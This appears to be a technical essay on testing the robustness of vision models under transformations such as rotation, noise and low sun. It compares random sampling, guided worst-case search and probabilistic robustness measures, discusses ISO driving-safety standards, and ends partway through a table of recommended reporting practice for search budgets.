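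Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation*, compared the share of failures along a search with the true failure rate for CIFAR-10 classifiers. They started from a correctly classified image and changed the noise on it over 5,000 steps. They estimated the true rate separately, using independent random samples of noise. For one network, the estimated true rate was 14.4%, and the share of failures along the search differed from that by 14.1 percentage points with the smallest steps and 19.1 with the largest.

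This is weak evidence about guided search. The standard errors are about 10 points, and even fresh random noise at every step, which has no bias, was off by 6.4 points. The searches also did not use the classifier's outputs to choose the next step, so any bias the experiment measured would come from the similarity between neighbouring steps, not from steering towards failures. Sorokin and Friedl's comparison is more direct.

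A tester can correct the bias if the search draws each value from a known distribution $q$. The corrected estimate gives every failure a weight:

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{failure at }\theta_i]\;\frac{r(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)} .$$

Suppose all angles in a 60-degree range are equally likely in use, and the model fails in a band 3 degrees wide, so its failure fraction is 5%. A search takes 80% of its draws from a 6-degree stretch that contains the band. Half of those draws fail, so the raw failure rate is 40%. The stretch covers 10% of the range but gets 80% of the draws, so each failure is weighted by 10/80, or 0.125. Multiplying 40% by 0.125 gives a corrected estimate of 5%.

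This correction, called importance sampling, works only if $q$ covers every region where the model might fail. CMA-ES, the optimiser in Eva-VLA, draws from a normal distribution with a known formula, so a tester could in principle calculate the weights. There is usually no such formula for the distribution of samples from a search that mixes and mutates earlier candidates.

Guided methods that do try to estimate a failure probability can make the opposite error and underestimate it. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026) tests such methods on engineering problems with known failure probabilities. Each method fits a fast approximate model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. When a method had not learned one of several separate failure regions, its median estimate was 67% of the true probability, compared with 99% when it had learned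 them all. All the errors from missing a region were underestimates, and in the worst run the estimate was 6% of the true value.

### What if nobody knows the distribution?

All these estimates depend on the distribution of transformations, which testers seldom know. Suppose a model fails only when the camera tilts by more than 25 degrees, and the test covers tilts of up to 30 degrees either way. If all angles are equally likely, the failure fraction is 17%. If the angles follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30, it is 1%. Testers cannot determine which figure is right for the camera in use by drawing more samples.

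A real network's probabilistic robustness can be this sensitive to the sampling distribution. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under three distributions of strong pixel noise within the same limits. Its probabilistic robustness was 47.1% for uniform noise, 30.6% for Gaussian noise and 29.8% for Laplace noise.

The most direct method is to find out how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a probability model of the operating domain and calculates how many random test cases a tester needs. If a model's true failure rate is 0.5%, showing that it is below 1% takes about 2,000 cases by the standard formula. This allows a 5% risk of passing a model whose failure rate is 1% and a 20% risk of not passing the model whose rate is 0.5%. The method suits conditions that people already record, such as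 rain and daylight. It is harder to apply to a new product whose cameras have not yet collected data.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, instead take the worst distribution in an allowed set. Writing $\mathcal R$ for the set and $p_r(x)$ for the failure fraction under distribution $r$, their measure for one image is

$$\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}\,\big(1-p_r(x)\big).$$

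The infimum is the greatest value that $1-p_r(x)$ never falls below. In the camera example, the tester might allow any bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation between 5 and 15 degrees. The failure fraction is highest at 15 degrees, so the tester would report the fraction found there, which is about 5%.

Let $w(x)$ be 1 if the model is right under every allowed transformation and 0 otherwise. Then for every distribution $r$ in the set,

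$$w(x) \;\le\; \inf_{r'\in\mathcal R}\big(1-p_{r'}(x)\big) \;\le\; 1-p_r(x).$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a model that is right under every transformation is right under any distribution of them. The right-hand inequality holds because the worst distribution in a set can't give a better result than any other distribution in it. Averaged over images, worst-case accuracy is therefore at most the new measure, which is at most ordinary probabilistic robustness. If the set includes distributions that put all the probability on a single transformation, the new measure equals worst-case accuracy. The tester has to justify a set of distributions instead of a single one, which is easier but still takes some knowledge of the conditions.

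To estimate the measure, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions so that noise drawn from it makes a fixed classifier fail as often as possible on its training images. They then draw noise from the mixture and count the failures on test images. All their tests add noise to pixels, and the main tests limit it to 16 grey levels out of 255. For the main tests, the table gives the percentage of correct answers among images that the network classified correctly without noise.

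| | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Worst fitted distribution | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 92.4 | 86.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 75.9 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet50, TinyImageNet | 96.2 | 93.6 | 59.9 | 0.0 |

The figures follow the predicted order. The choice of measure can also change which model scores higher. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18 scores higher than ResNet50 under uniform noise but lower under the worst fitted distribution.

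The fitted distribution is probably not the true worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that letting the distribution vary from image to image can only lower the measure or leave it unchanged. In their ResNet18 test, however, the measure rose from 73.3% with one distribution for all images to 84.2% with distributions that depended on the image, so the image-dependent fit must have missed a worse distribution. Like accuracy under any incomplete search, the estimate can only be too high, so it is not a conservative estimate. In the same test, the measure was 64.9% with distributions that depended on the correct label, well below the 76.3% in the main results.

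For a natural transformation with one or two parameters, a tester may not need to fit anything. For rotation, running the model at every half degree from −30 to 30 degrees takes 121 evaluations per image. The tester can then weight the stored results to approximate the failure fraction under any smooth distribution of angles, and look for the worst distribution without running the model again.

### Does adversarial training raise probabilistic robustness?

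Adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst pixel noise a search can find, did well in *PRBench*. Zhang and colleagues say the gain in probabilistic robustness comes "for free".

Their scores count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so they don't show how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Multiplying each score by that accuracy gives the share of all images that the network classifies correctly both before and after random noise is added. The table gives this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 3% and up to 12% of the pixel range. PGD is the standard form of adversarial training, and KL-PGD is a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduce.

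| Training | Accuracy without noise | Robustness, 3% and 12% noise | Share of all images, 3% and 12% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 97.6, 47.1 | 92.6, 44.6 |
| Random uniform noise | 94.2 | 99.1, 70.5 | 93.3, 66.4 |
| Random Gaussian noise | 93.3 | 99.4, 85.3 | 92.8, 79.6 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 99.6, 94.9 | 83.5, 79.5 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6 | 99.6, 94.7 | 87.2, 82.9 |

For mild noise, PGD training has a higher robustness score than ordinary training, but its accuracy over all images is 9 percentage points lower. For strong noise, it does far better than ordinary training and about as well as training on random Gaussian noise. PGD training takes 30 seconds per pass through the training images, compared with 3 seconds for training on random noise.

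*PRBench* tests only noise added to pixels, and the benefit of adversarial training doesn't seem to carry over to most natural transformations. In Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend's tests on CIFAR-10, a network trained adversarially against pixel noise was less accurate than a normally trained one under random rotations (74.5% against 76.8%), shifts (79.3% against 89.6%) and changes in brightness and contrast (73.9% against 92.7%). It was more accurate only under blur (42.9% against 18.1%).

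## Which approach suits an average-case claim, and which a safety-critical one?

Random sampling suits a claim about how often a model fails, and a fixed severity grid suits a comparison of two models. A safety-critical claim usually needs a worst-case search as well, because a model with a low average error rate can still fail nearly always under a particular condition.

### Four claims and the evidence for each

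| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model A beats model B on common corruptions | Both models' results on the same fixed grid | A separate guided search on each model |
| The error rate in the operating domain is below $r$ | Random draws from the conditions of use, with an upper confidence limit below $r$ | The mean over a severity grid, or the share of failures in a guided search |
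| No allowed transformation causes an error | A proof, or a check of every distinct image | A search or a random sample that finds no failure |
| Testers have looked for dangerous conditions and dealt with them | A search over conditions, with a remedy and a retest for each hazard found | An error rate alone |

A comparison is most precise when both models are tested on the same images. Suppose a tester runs models A and B on the same 10,000 foggy images, and only A is right on 400 of them and only B on 300. A leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of 0.26 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead. If the tester instead used a separate random set of 10,000 images for each model, and both were about 70% accurate, the standard error would be 0.65 points, and chance could easily produce the same lead. Random sampling is just as precise as a fixed grid if the tester saves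 the draws and reuses them for both models.

Guided search is a poor basis for comparing models A and B because its result depends on how well the search works on each model. If A's loss has more low local maxima than B's, a gradient search will get stuck more often on A, and A will look more robust than it is.

To support a claim about the error rate in the operating domain, the tester samples both images and transformations from that domain and compares each answer with the correct label. Comparing answers only with the model's own answers on the original images doesn't determine the error rate. If a model gets 10% of the originals wrong and its answer changes in 1% of trials, its error rate on the transformed images could be anywhere from 9% to 11%.

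A proof can also support a claim about the average error rate. If it shows that a model is right under every allowed transformation on 98% of a large random sample of images, the model's error rate is at most about 2%, and the tester doesn't need to know how often each transformation occurs. In practice, though, the share of images that can be certified is usually too low for this to be useful.

A search is a good way to disprove the claim that no allowed transformation causes an error, because one failure is enough to refute it. Finding no failure doesn't prove the claim. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on formal methods for neural networks, makes the same distinction. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis (ISO/IEC, 2023). A formal method ends in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive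 result, and according to the standard, large networks can be a problem for such methods.

A low failure rate under random sampling cannot replace a proof of worst-case robustness. A 2021 training method cited in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) made errors under random perturbations less likely but left worst-case robustness close to zero.

The claim that testers have looked for dangerous conditions is about their work as well as the model. To support it, they need to list the conditions they searched, the failures they found, the changes they made in response and how the system performed afterwards. The claim doesn't imply that no other dangerous conditions exist.

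### The argument for rates

Zhao argues that worst-case robustness matters mainly for security. An attacker looks for a change that makes a model fail, so it matters whether one exists. Fog and camera tilt aren't chosen to cause errors. Zhao concludes that, without attackers, it is enough to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable threshold. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues also call the probabilistic view arguably more relevant to real-world use.

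*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes worst-case training as overly conservative and ordinary training as brittle, and recommends robustness to most perturbations instead of all. It compares this to similar approaches in other fields: control theory, where engineers may require a controller to work with high probability, and smoothed analysis, which studies algorithms that are slow on a few contrived inputs but fast on nearly all others.

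Zhao also argues that safety is a property of the whole system. A vision model may work alongside other sensors, an automatic stop and a human supervisor, and a test of the model alone covers none of them. An acceptable error rate therefore has to come from an analysis of the whole system.

A safety analysis starts with the right unit for measuring failures. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control, from those that act on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. A camera that has to recognise a person in a danger zone once a week, and fails 0.1% of the time, would fail about once in 19 years. A camera that processes ten frames a second and errs on 0.1% of them would make 36 errors an hour.

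Counting those errors doesn't show how many of them matter. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) scored errors on two driving datasets by their consequences. They calculated how much speed the car would lose by reacting to an object that isn't there, and how hard it would have to brake for an object it had missed. They also measured the steering needed to avoid a predicted collision. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their chosen thresholds.

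A model's error rate may therefore fall only because it makes fewer of the errors that didn't matter. But the 65% to 93% figure also depends on the thresholds. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding and ranking failures, not as a substitute for tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives. *PEM* (2023), which models perception errors for simulated driving tests, notes that no perception measure easily suits every driving program, because different driving styles need different perception quality.

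Safety arguments often omit the step from model errors to accidents. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes an argument whose top-level claim is a limit on crashes per million miles and whose lowest-level claim is that a detector finds traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in the argument shows how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Zhao acknowledges that finding a rigorous general method for this step is still an open problem. The transformations must match the conditions of use, and an error in the test must correspond to a failure of the system.

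Zhao's point about whole systems is right, but it doesn't always favour an average rate. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of obstacles, and the car is in danger only if both miss the same one. If the misses are independent, this happens for 0.01% of obstacles. If both sensors fail completely in the same heavy snow and work perfectly otherwise, it happens for 1%. Each sensor's average miss rate is the same in both cases, so an engineer also needs to know the conditions in which each sensor fails.

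### Six minutes in a hundred hours

The conditions that cause a vision model to fail can also last for many frames. If a car's model is wrong 0.1% of the time, it is wrong for a total of six minutes in 100 hours of driving. At ten frames a second, that is 3,600 wrong frames out of 3.6 million.

If the errors fall on frames independently, nearly all of them are isolated. Two errors in a row would happen about four times in the 100 hours, and the chance of three in a row at any point in that time would be about 1 in 280. Tracking software uses earlier frames to predict where an object will be, so it can usually fill a gap of one or two frames.

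The same 3,600 errors could also come in one continuous spell of low sun. At 50 km/h, the car would travel five kilometres while its vision model was wrong on every frame. Tracking could carry forward objects detected before the spell, but not a pedestrian who stepped onto the road during it. Other sensors may still prevent an accident. A specification for the safety of driver assistance (ISO, 2019) lists a rising sun ahead of the car as a condition that can affect a camera. One remedy it gives for glare is to continue with radar and other sensors and limit what the system may do.

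Randomly sampled frames would give an error rate of about 0.1% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a tester has to record how long runs of errors last or calculate the error rate for each condition.

Persistence also makes the 0.1% much less certain, because a single spell of low sun is one event, however many frames it spans. If spells occur independently and each lasts six minutes, seeing one in 100 hours is compatible with anything from one spell in about 4,000 hours to one in 18. The error rate could then be anywhere from 0.0025% to 0.56%. Treating the 3.6 million frames as independent would give a much narrower 95% confidence interval, from 0.097% to 0.103%.

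Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of such gaps in a driving simulator. They replaced a car's perception with a program that knew where every object was but randomly dropped objects for some frames. The simulated car approached another vehicle and followed it to a red light. The researchers varied both the share of time the car detected the vehicle and the average length of the gaps, and ran every setting at least 30 times. They argue that, when the surroundings change quickly, losing track of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period.

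Two systems with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how often they lose the vehicle ahead for more than a second. Suppose each misses the vehicle 10% of the time, and the lengths of the gaps in detection follow an exponential distribution. A system whose gaps average a tenth of a second has one longer than a second about every six hours, while a system whose gaps average two seconds has 109 that long every hour.

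Salay and colleagues build their safety argument on patterns like these. They pair a driving situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may miss an oncoming vehicle for several frames and pull out in front of it. One possible pattern is missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. The argument then sets separate limits for each condition $c$ that affects perception:

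$$P(\text{pattern}) = \sum_c P(\text{pattern}\mid c)\,P(c).$$

Suppose 1% of left turns take place in low sun, and the pattern occurs in one in 100 of those turns but only one in 100,000 others. Over all turns, it occurs about once in 9,100, and 91% of the dangerous cases happen in low sun. Separating the rates by lighting shows the engineer what to fix first, which the average alone would not.

### The worst condition for all images

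Worst-case accuracy is too strict for a condition that lasts, because it lets every image have its own worst transformation. A camera that gets knocked out of line stays at the same angle until somebody straightens it, so every image has the same tilt. The relevant figure is the one in Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula, accuracy at the single worst value for the whole set of images:

$$A_{\text{cond}} = \min_{\theta\in\Theta}\, \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)}\big[f(T(x;\theta)) = y\big].$$

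It can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, because an image that passes at every angle also passes at this one. It can't be higher than average-case accuracy either, because the accuracy at the worst angle is at most the average over angles:

$$A_{\text{worst}} \le A_{\text{cond}} \le A_{\text{avg}} .$$

Engstrom and colleagues' standard ImageNet network had 67.9% accuracy under a random rotation and 45.0% when each image was rotated to the worst of 31 angles. If the failing angles are scattered differently for each image, as their plots suggest, a fixed tilt might lower accuracy little more than a random one. If most of the failures occur near 30 degrees, accuracy on images from a camera stuck at that angle could be almost as low as 45.0%. A tester who has already run a grid search can find out which is true by averaging the stored results at each angle, without running the model again.

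A guided search for lasting conditions should therefore score each candidate condition by the model's error rate over many images. *TESTNAV* does this for combinations of corruptions. Searching for the highest loss on one image at a time doesn't identify which conditions cause errors across many images.

### The argument for search, and two objections

Random tests can easily miss a rare condition that a large fleet will encounter regularly. Suppose a model fails in a situation that arises once in a million hours of driving. A tester has a 1% chance of encountering it in 10,000 hours of random tests. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, will encounter it about every ten days.

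The risk may also be very uneven across users. A driver who commutes east at sunrise could face the same low sun every clear morning for weeks, while most of the fleet never does. A low fleet average could therefore understate that driver's risk.

Under the 2019 ISO specification, a system's response to a known hazard is acceptable only if the probability of a dangerous event is below a target and no scenario is systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. Its example is a structure that always makes automatic emergency braking stop a car too hard. The structure may be so rare that the fleet easily meets its target, but a car that passes it every day will brake too hard each time.

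Worst-case search can find implausible cases, as its critics point out. A simulator can combine fog, glare and an odd camera angle in ways that no driver will ever meet. But if the search varies physically meaningful parameters, a tester can check whether a case is plausible. For example, weather records and vehicle logs can show how often the sun is within 10 degrees of the road ahead, whereas no such records exist for a particular pattern of pixel noise.

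An unlikely failure also doesn't have to stop a release. ISO gives the example of a radar-based emergency brake that reacts to manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans. The engineers first limit how hard or how long the system may brake. Tests then show that only a moving can still triggers it, and the engineers accept this because a can moving in front of the car is very rare. They use the search to find the hazard and an estimate of its frequency to decide what to do about it. The example assumes that moving cans are rare, and a measured frequency would be better evidence.

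The other objection is that search doesn't produce a failure rate, but a tester can measure one after the search has found a dangerous condition. Suppose the search finds that a model often fails when the sun is low and straight ahead, and vehicle logs show that the sun is in that position for 0.2% of driving time. If the model then fails on 200 of 400 random cases drawn from that condition, low sun contributes about $0.2\% \times 50\% = 0.1\%$ to the overall error rate.

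That figure is only a lower estimate of the total, because the search may have missed other conditions. To get an upper limit, the tester also has to sample the remaining 99.8%. Suppose 3,700 random cases from there produce no failure. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, the failure rate is at most 55% in low sun and 0.1% elsewhere, so with 95% confidence the overall rate is at most

$$0.002\times 0.55 + 0.998\times 0.001 \approx 0.21\% .$$

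This is a valid limit regardless of the search method if the cases in each group are independent and the tester fixes the boundaries of the condition before drawing the samples. It also keeps the 50% failure rate in low sun visible.

### What the draft standard on statistical methods requires

ISO and IEC are preparing standard 24029-3, a companion to 24029-2 for statistical methods. In the draft dated 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) require developers to define the conditions in which a network is meant to work and the perturbations it should withstand, and to set and justify thresholds before the assessment. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in mid-2026, so its requirements may change.

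What the threshold limits depends on the method:

| Method in the draft | What the threshold limits |
|---|---|
| Compare performance in normal and abnormal conditions | The drop in performance |
| Apply a known perturbation and count failed tests | The failure rate |
| Estimate how likely the network is to violate a robustness property | The violation probability |

These are mostly claims about rates. In their draft, ISO/IEC cite Webb and colleagues' multi-level splitting among the possible methods for violation probabilities. Such methods can explore the whole input space and find counterexamples, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that they are not sound in the sense used for formal proofs.

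A network passes if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. The draft prescribes neither a confidence level nor a minimum number of tests, which is a serious gap. With a threshold of 1%, a network that fails nine of 1,000 tests would pass at 0.9%, although the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 1.7%. A network that has no failures in only 50 tests would also pass, although its true failure rate could be almost 6%.

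Other requirements help to expose failures confined to particular conditions. Developers must check each part of the operating domain against its own threshold, so good results in ordinary daylight can't offset poor ones in low sun, as long as the developer has made low sun a separate part. The ISO/IEC draft also requires tests on "meaningful combinations of perturbations", in addition to testing each one separately where possible. It does not specify how to choose the combinations, but a guided search such as *TESTNAV* is one way.

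The draft covers sequences as well as single images. Developers of a network that controls a machine may need to know whether a series of outputs could put the machine in a dangerous state. ISO/IEC warn that statistical tests can miss such sequences and that the likelihood of the missed ones is hard to estimate. They recommend sampling only when the network has few enough possible outputs and the tester can run enough sequences. Six minutes of camera images in low sun are such a sequence, so testing independent frames would not be enough.

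The draft's measure of adversarial robustness is the share of inputs a network gets wrong when somebody perturbs them up to a fixed limit. Its examples include two gradient methods, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and Projected Gradient Descent, which takes many small steps while staying within the limit. Both suit pixel noise, but gradient search did worse than ten random draws on rotation and shift in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment. The list is not exhaustive, so a tester can use a lattice or DIRECT instead, but a developer who applied only the named gradient methods to rotations could follow the draft and still report far too few failures.

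### Known and unknown conditions in road vehicles

ISO 21448 covers hazards in driver assistance and automated driving that arise even though nothing in the car is broken, for example because a camera can't perceive the road correctly. The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour (ISO, 2022). In one example, an emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign as a vehicle and stops the car on a motorway, and the triggering condition is whatever caused the misidentification.

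The standard also calls for acceptance criteria, such as no more than one accident in a stated number of kilometres, and for targets that show whether the system meets those criteria. It has separate chapters on known and unknown scenarios. *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, from the vehicle-testing standards association ASAM, summarises the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of encountering unknown, unsafe ones.

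Search and sampling fit this division well. A search over light, weather and camera position can turn unknown hazards into known ones, which engineers can then fix or exclude from the operating domain. Random tests under representative conditions can bound how often the remaining unknown hazards occur. The 2019 specification, which ISO has since replaced with the 2022 edition, listed both randomised tests and worst-case scenario analysis as ways to evaluate the remaining risk.

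ISO 21448 conflicts with Zhao's view that worst cases matter mainly for security. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, but it still requires manufacturers to identify the conditions that trigger hazardous behaviour and to evaluate the system's response. Zhao is right that the remaining risk doesn't have to be zero. But a manufacturer that reports only an average error rate can't show that it has looked for triggering conditions such as low sun.

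## How should a search budget be reported?

A manufacturer that searches for dangerous conditions also has to report how hard it searched, because an incomplete search gives only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. The standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues had an accuracy of 62.7% under a search of 200 gradient steps and 2.8% under a search of the lattice. Both figures are correct upper limits, but a reader who sees only the 62.7% can't tell whether the model is robust or the search was weak.

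### Rankings that depend on the search

A weak search can also make the wrong model look better. The table compares accuracy for standard networks and networks trained against pixel noise, with the higher figure of each pair in bold.

| | MNIST: standard, noise-trained | CIFAR-10: standard, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8, **81.2** | **62.7**, 33.2 |
| Worst of 10 | **73.3**, 51.2 | **20.1**, 19.4 |
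| Grid search | **26.0**, 1.2 | 2.8, **6.0** |

On MNIST, the noise-trained network is slightly ahead of the standard network under the gradient search but 25 points behind it on the grid. On CIFAR-10, the standard network leads by 29 points under the gradient search, and the ranking also changes between ten draws and the grid.

A report has to name the search method as well as its budget, because the number of evaluations alone doesn't measure how thorough the search was. On MNIST, ten random draws gave the same ranking as the grid, while 200 gradient steps gave the opposite ranking.

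Yang and colleagues found a similar reversal among networks all trained on difficult rotations and shifts. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracies, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Gradient search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult copies only | 89.9 | 69.7 |
| Difficult copies and originals | 88.8 | 64.3 |
| Difficult copies and originals, with consistency penalty | 88.2 | 77.7 |

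The penalised networks are 1.7 points less accurate than those trained only on difficult copies under the gradient search, but 8 points more accurate on the grid. The standard errors are at most 0.35 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. On CIFAR-100, the ranking is the same under both searches, but the three methods' accuracies are all between 65% and 66% under the gradient search and range from 33% to 53% on the grid.

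The evidence for newer models is thinner. *VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about an image with a probability, a choice, a score or a box around an object. Fixed settings of rotation, perspective and mirroring made Clef-Flash 9B fail on 19.5% of the multiple-choice questions it had answered correctly, and Drex Max on 12.2%. A guided search raised these rates to 35.1% and 41.8%, so Drex Max became the one that failed more often. Judging by the percentages, there were probably fewer than 100 questions per model, so chance could explain this reversal.

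### What published studies disclose

*A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms* (Arcuri and Briand, 2011) reviews software engineering papers from 2009 and identifies 16 that used randomized algorithms. In half of these, the algorithm was evaluated on a single run, and only six used at least 30 runs. None reported a standardised measure of how much better one method was than another.

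Studies of vision models still differ widely in what they report:

| Study | Effort | Repeats | What ends the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues | 10 draws, 200 gradient steps or 775 lattice points per image | None reported | A fixed number of evaluations |
| Wang and colleagues (GeoRobust) | 667 to 1,295 queries per image on average | None needed, as the search has no random element | A limit on rounds, queries or box size |
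| Zeng and colleagues | 7.2 queries per image on average | Up to three queries to confirm a failure | A query limit at the latest |
| Humeniuk and Reid | 220 simulator trials per search | Five searches per robot arm | A fixed number of trials |

Running time is useful, but it can't replace a count of evaluations. When Wang and colleagues made GeoRobust search more boxes and cut them more finely, the time per image rose from 6.9 to 16.1 seconds, but the number of queries grew by a larger factor because many ran in parallel. The same search would also take a different time on different hardware. A count of evaluations doesn't show how long each one takes, even though a gradient step takes more computation than a plain query and a robot trial can take minutes.

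Testers also need to identify the exact model they tested. Wang and colleagues could not properly reload the ImageNet classifiers from an earlier study, so they tested another network with the same architecture. Zeng and colleagues named the version of their main target, jev-1.14.0, and kept each model's settings fixed.

A study can describe its search budget in detail and still summarise it misleadingly. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran each search method 100 times per image, with 500 candidates in each of up to 500 rounds. At the lowest noise limit, one method succeeded in 2.6% of runs, and its average number of rounds to the first success was 1.0. That average includes only the successful runs. The other 97.4% used all 500 rounds, so the average run lasted at least 487. Another method never succeeded,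 but the table lists its average as 0.0, which looks like the best result. These tests used pixel noise, but the same reporting problem can arise with rotation or fog.

### Accuracy as a curve

A curve of accuracy against budget avoids this problem. For each image $i$, the tester records the number $\tau_i$ of the evaluation at which the model first fails, and sets it to infinity if the search finds no failure. For $N$ images, accuracy at a budget of $b$ evaluations is

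$$\hat A(b) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : \tau_i > b\,\}.$$

One search with a budget of 500 gives the results at every budget up to 500 without further evaluations. Arcuri and Briand recommend a simple version of this, comparing success rates at both half the time limit and the full limit.

The curve is also more informative than an average count of evaluations. If a model fails at 1% of transformations, random sampling takes 100 draws on average to find a failure, but half of all searches find one within 69 draws, and the most likely number of draws is one. Arcuri and Briand give an example in which three runs need 24, 2 and 274 tests, so the mean of 100 is far from all three.

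A flat curve shows only that this search has stopped finding failures. A gradient search stuck at low local maxima of the loss can level off at an accuracy far above the accuracy under a grid search. A point early on the curve may also differ from the result of a search planned for that budget. Some methods explore widely at first and concentrate on likely failures later, so stopping them after 100 of 500 evaluations leaves out their most productive part.

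### Random baselines and repeated searches

Arcuri and Briand argue that testers should always compare a search with random sampling, since the problem may be easy enough for random sampling to solve. They give the example of an award-winning 2009 paper on automatic bug repair, whose evolutionary search started from 40 random candidates and ran for ten generations. For half of the programs, the search needed at most 41 evaluations on average, so it usually found a repair among the initial random candidates.

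A fair comparison gives worst-case search and random sampling the same query budget. In *VisualJevBench*, removing the feedback that guides the search lowered the average success rate from 50.8% to 38.6% under the same query limit. The search with feedback also used fewer queries, 7.2 per image compared with 13.6 without it.

Repeating the search with different random seeds shows how much its result depends on luck. Arcuri and Briand recommend running each method at least 1,000 times, or explaining why this was impossible and how long all the runs took. For Humeniuk and Reid's suction arm, 1,000 searches of 220 trials would take almost two years at 280 seconds per trial, which is a sufficient reason to run fewer.

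A test on many separate images needs far fewer repeats, because luck on one image tends to cancel out luck on another. If a search finds a failure on image $i$ with probability $q_i$, independently of the other images, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy from seed to seed is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt N}.$$

That is at most 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000, so five or ten seeds are usually enough for image classifiers. This does not carry over to a search over simulated scenes, because every candidate depends on the ones before it.

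Training is also partly random. Yang and colleagues' grid accuracy of 18.9% for ordinary training on house numbers has a standard error of 1.3 points over five training runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points between single networks. The grid was the same each time, so all the variation came from training. A claim about a training method therefore needs several trained networks, in addition to the repeated searches needed for a claim about one network.

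Arcuri and Briand recommend comparing two search methods with $\hat A_{12}$, the probability that a run of one method gives a higher result than a run of the other. If each method has five runs and the guided search finds more failures in 23 of the 25 possible pairings, with no ties, $\hat A_{12}$ is 0.92. A value of 0.5 means no difference. They advise reporting it alongside a significance test, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Tests for Assessing Randomized Algorithms* (2012) is their later paper on the same subject.

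### Models that change their answers

Some models, especially commercial ones that answer questions about images, can give different answers to the same image and question. With these models, a search is likely to pick up errors that occur by chance, because it makes many attempts and keeps the worst result.

Zeng and colleagues count a failure only if the model is wrong at least twice in up to three queries with the same altered image. If the model errs with probability $e$ each time, independently, the chance of this is

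$$3e^2 - 2e^3 .$$

At $e = 2\%$ the chance of a false alarm is only 0.12%, but it adds up over a long search. The table gives the chance of at least one false alarm on an image where no transformation raises the model's error rate above its usual 2%.

| Transformations tried | One wrong answer counts | Two out of three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 11% |
| 775 | almost 100% | 60% |

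In *VisualJevBench*, answers on unaltered images flipped less than 2% of the time for three of the four question types and less than 5% for boxes. The searches averaged only 7.2 queries per image, so such flips should rarely cause false alarms. The same rule would be much too weak for a search over 775 transformations.

A better check for long searches is to query the chosen transformation again after the search ends, perhaps 20 times. The report should give the share of wrong answers among these new queries only. The earlier answers are biased because the search chose that transformation for its wrong answers.

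The tester must also decide how often a model has to be wrong on a transformed image for the transformation to count as a failure. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will meet the two-out-of-three rule, with at least two wrong answers in three queries, in only 22% of attempts, yet a 30% error rate could be unacceptable in a safety-critical system. The reported budget should also include these repeated queries.

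### A reporting list and a worked example

The table lists what a report should contain, with an invented test of a road-sign classifier as an example.

| What to report | Why it matters | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and images | Another version may behave differently | Version 3.2; 1,000 photographs, 96.0% correct before transformation |
| Parameter range and distribution | The range defines the worst case, and the distribution affects the random baseline | Rotation up to 15° and shift up to 10 pixels either way, brightness factor 0.5 to 1.5; all values equally likely |
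| Interpolation and padding | They change the pixels that the model receives | Bilinear interpolation; mirrored edges |
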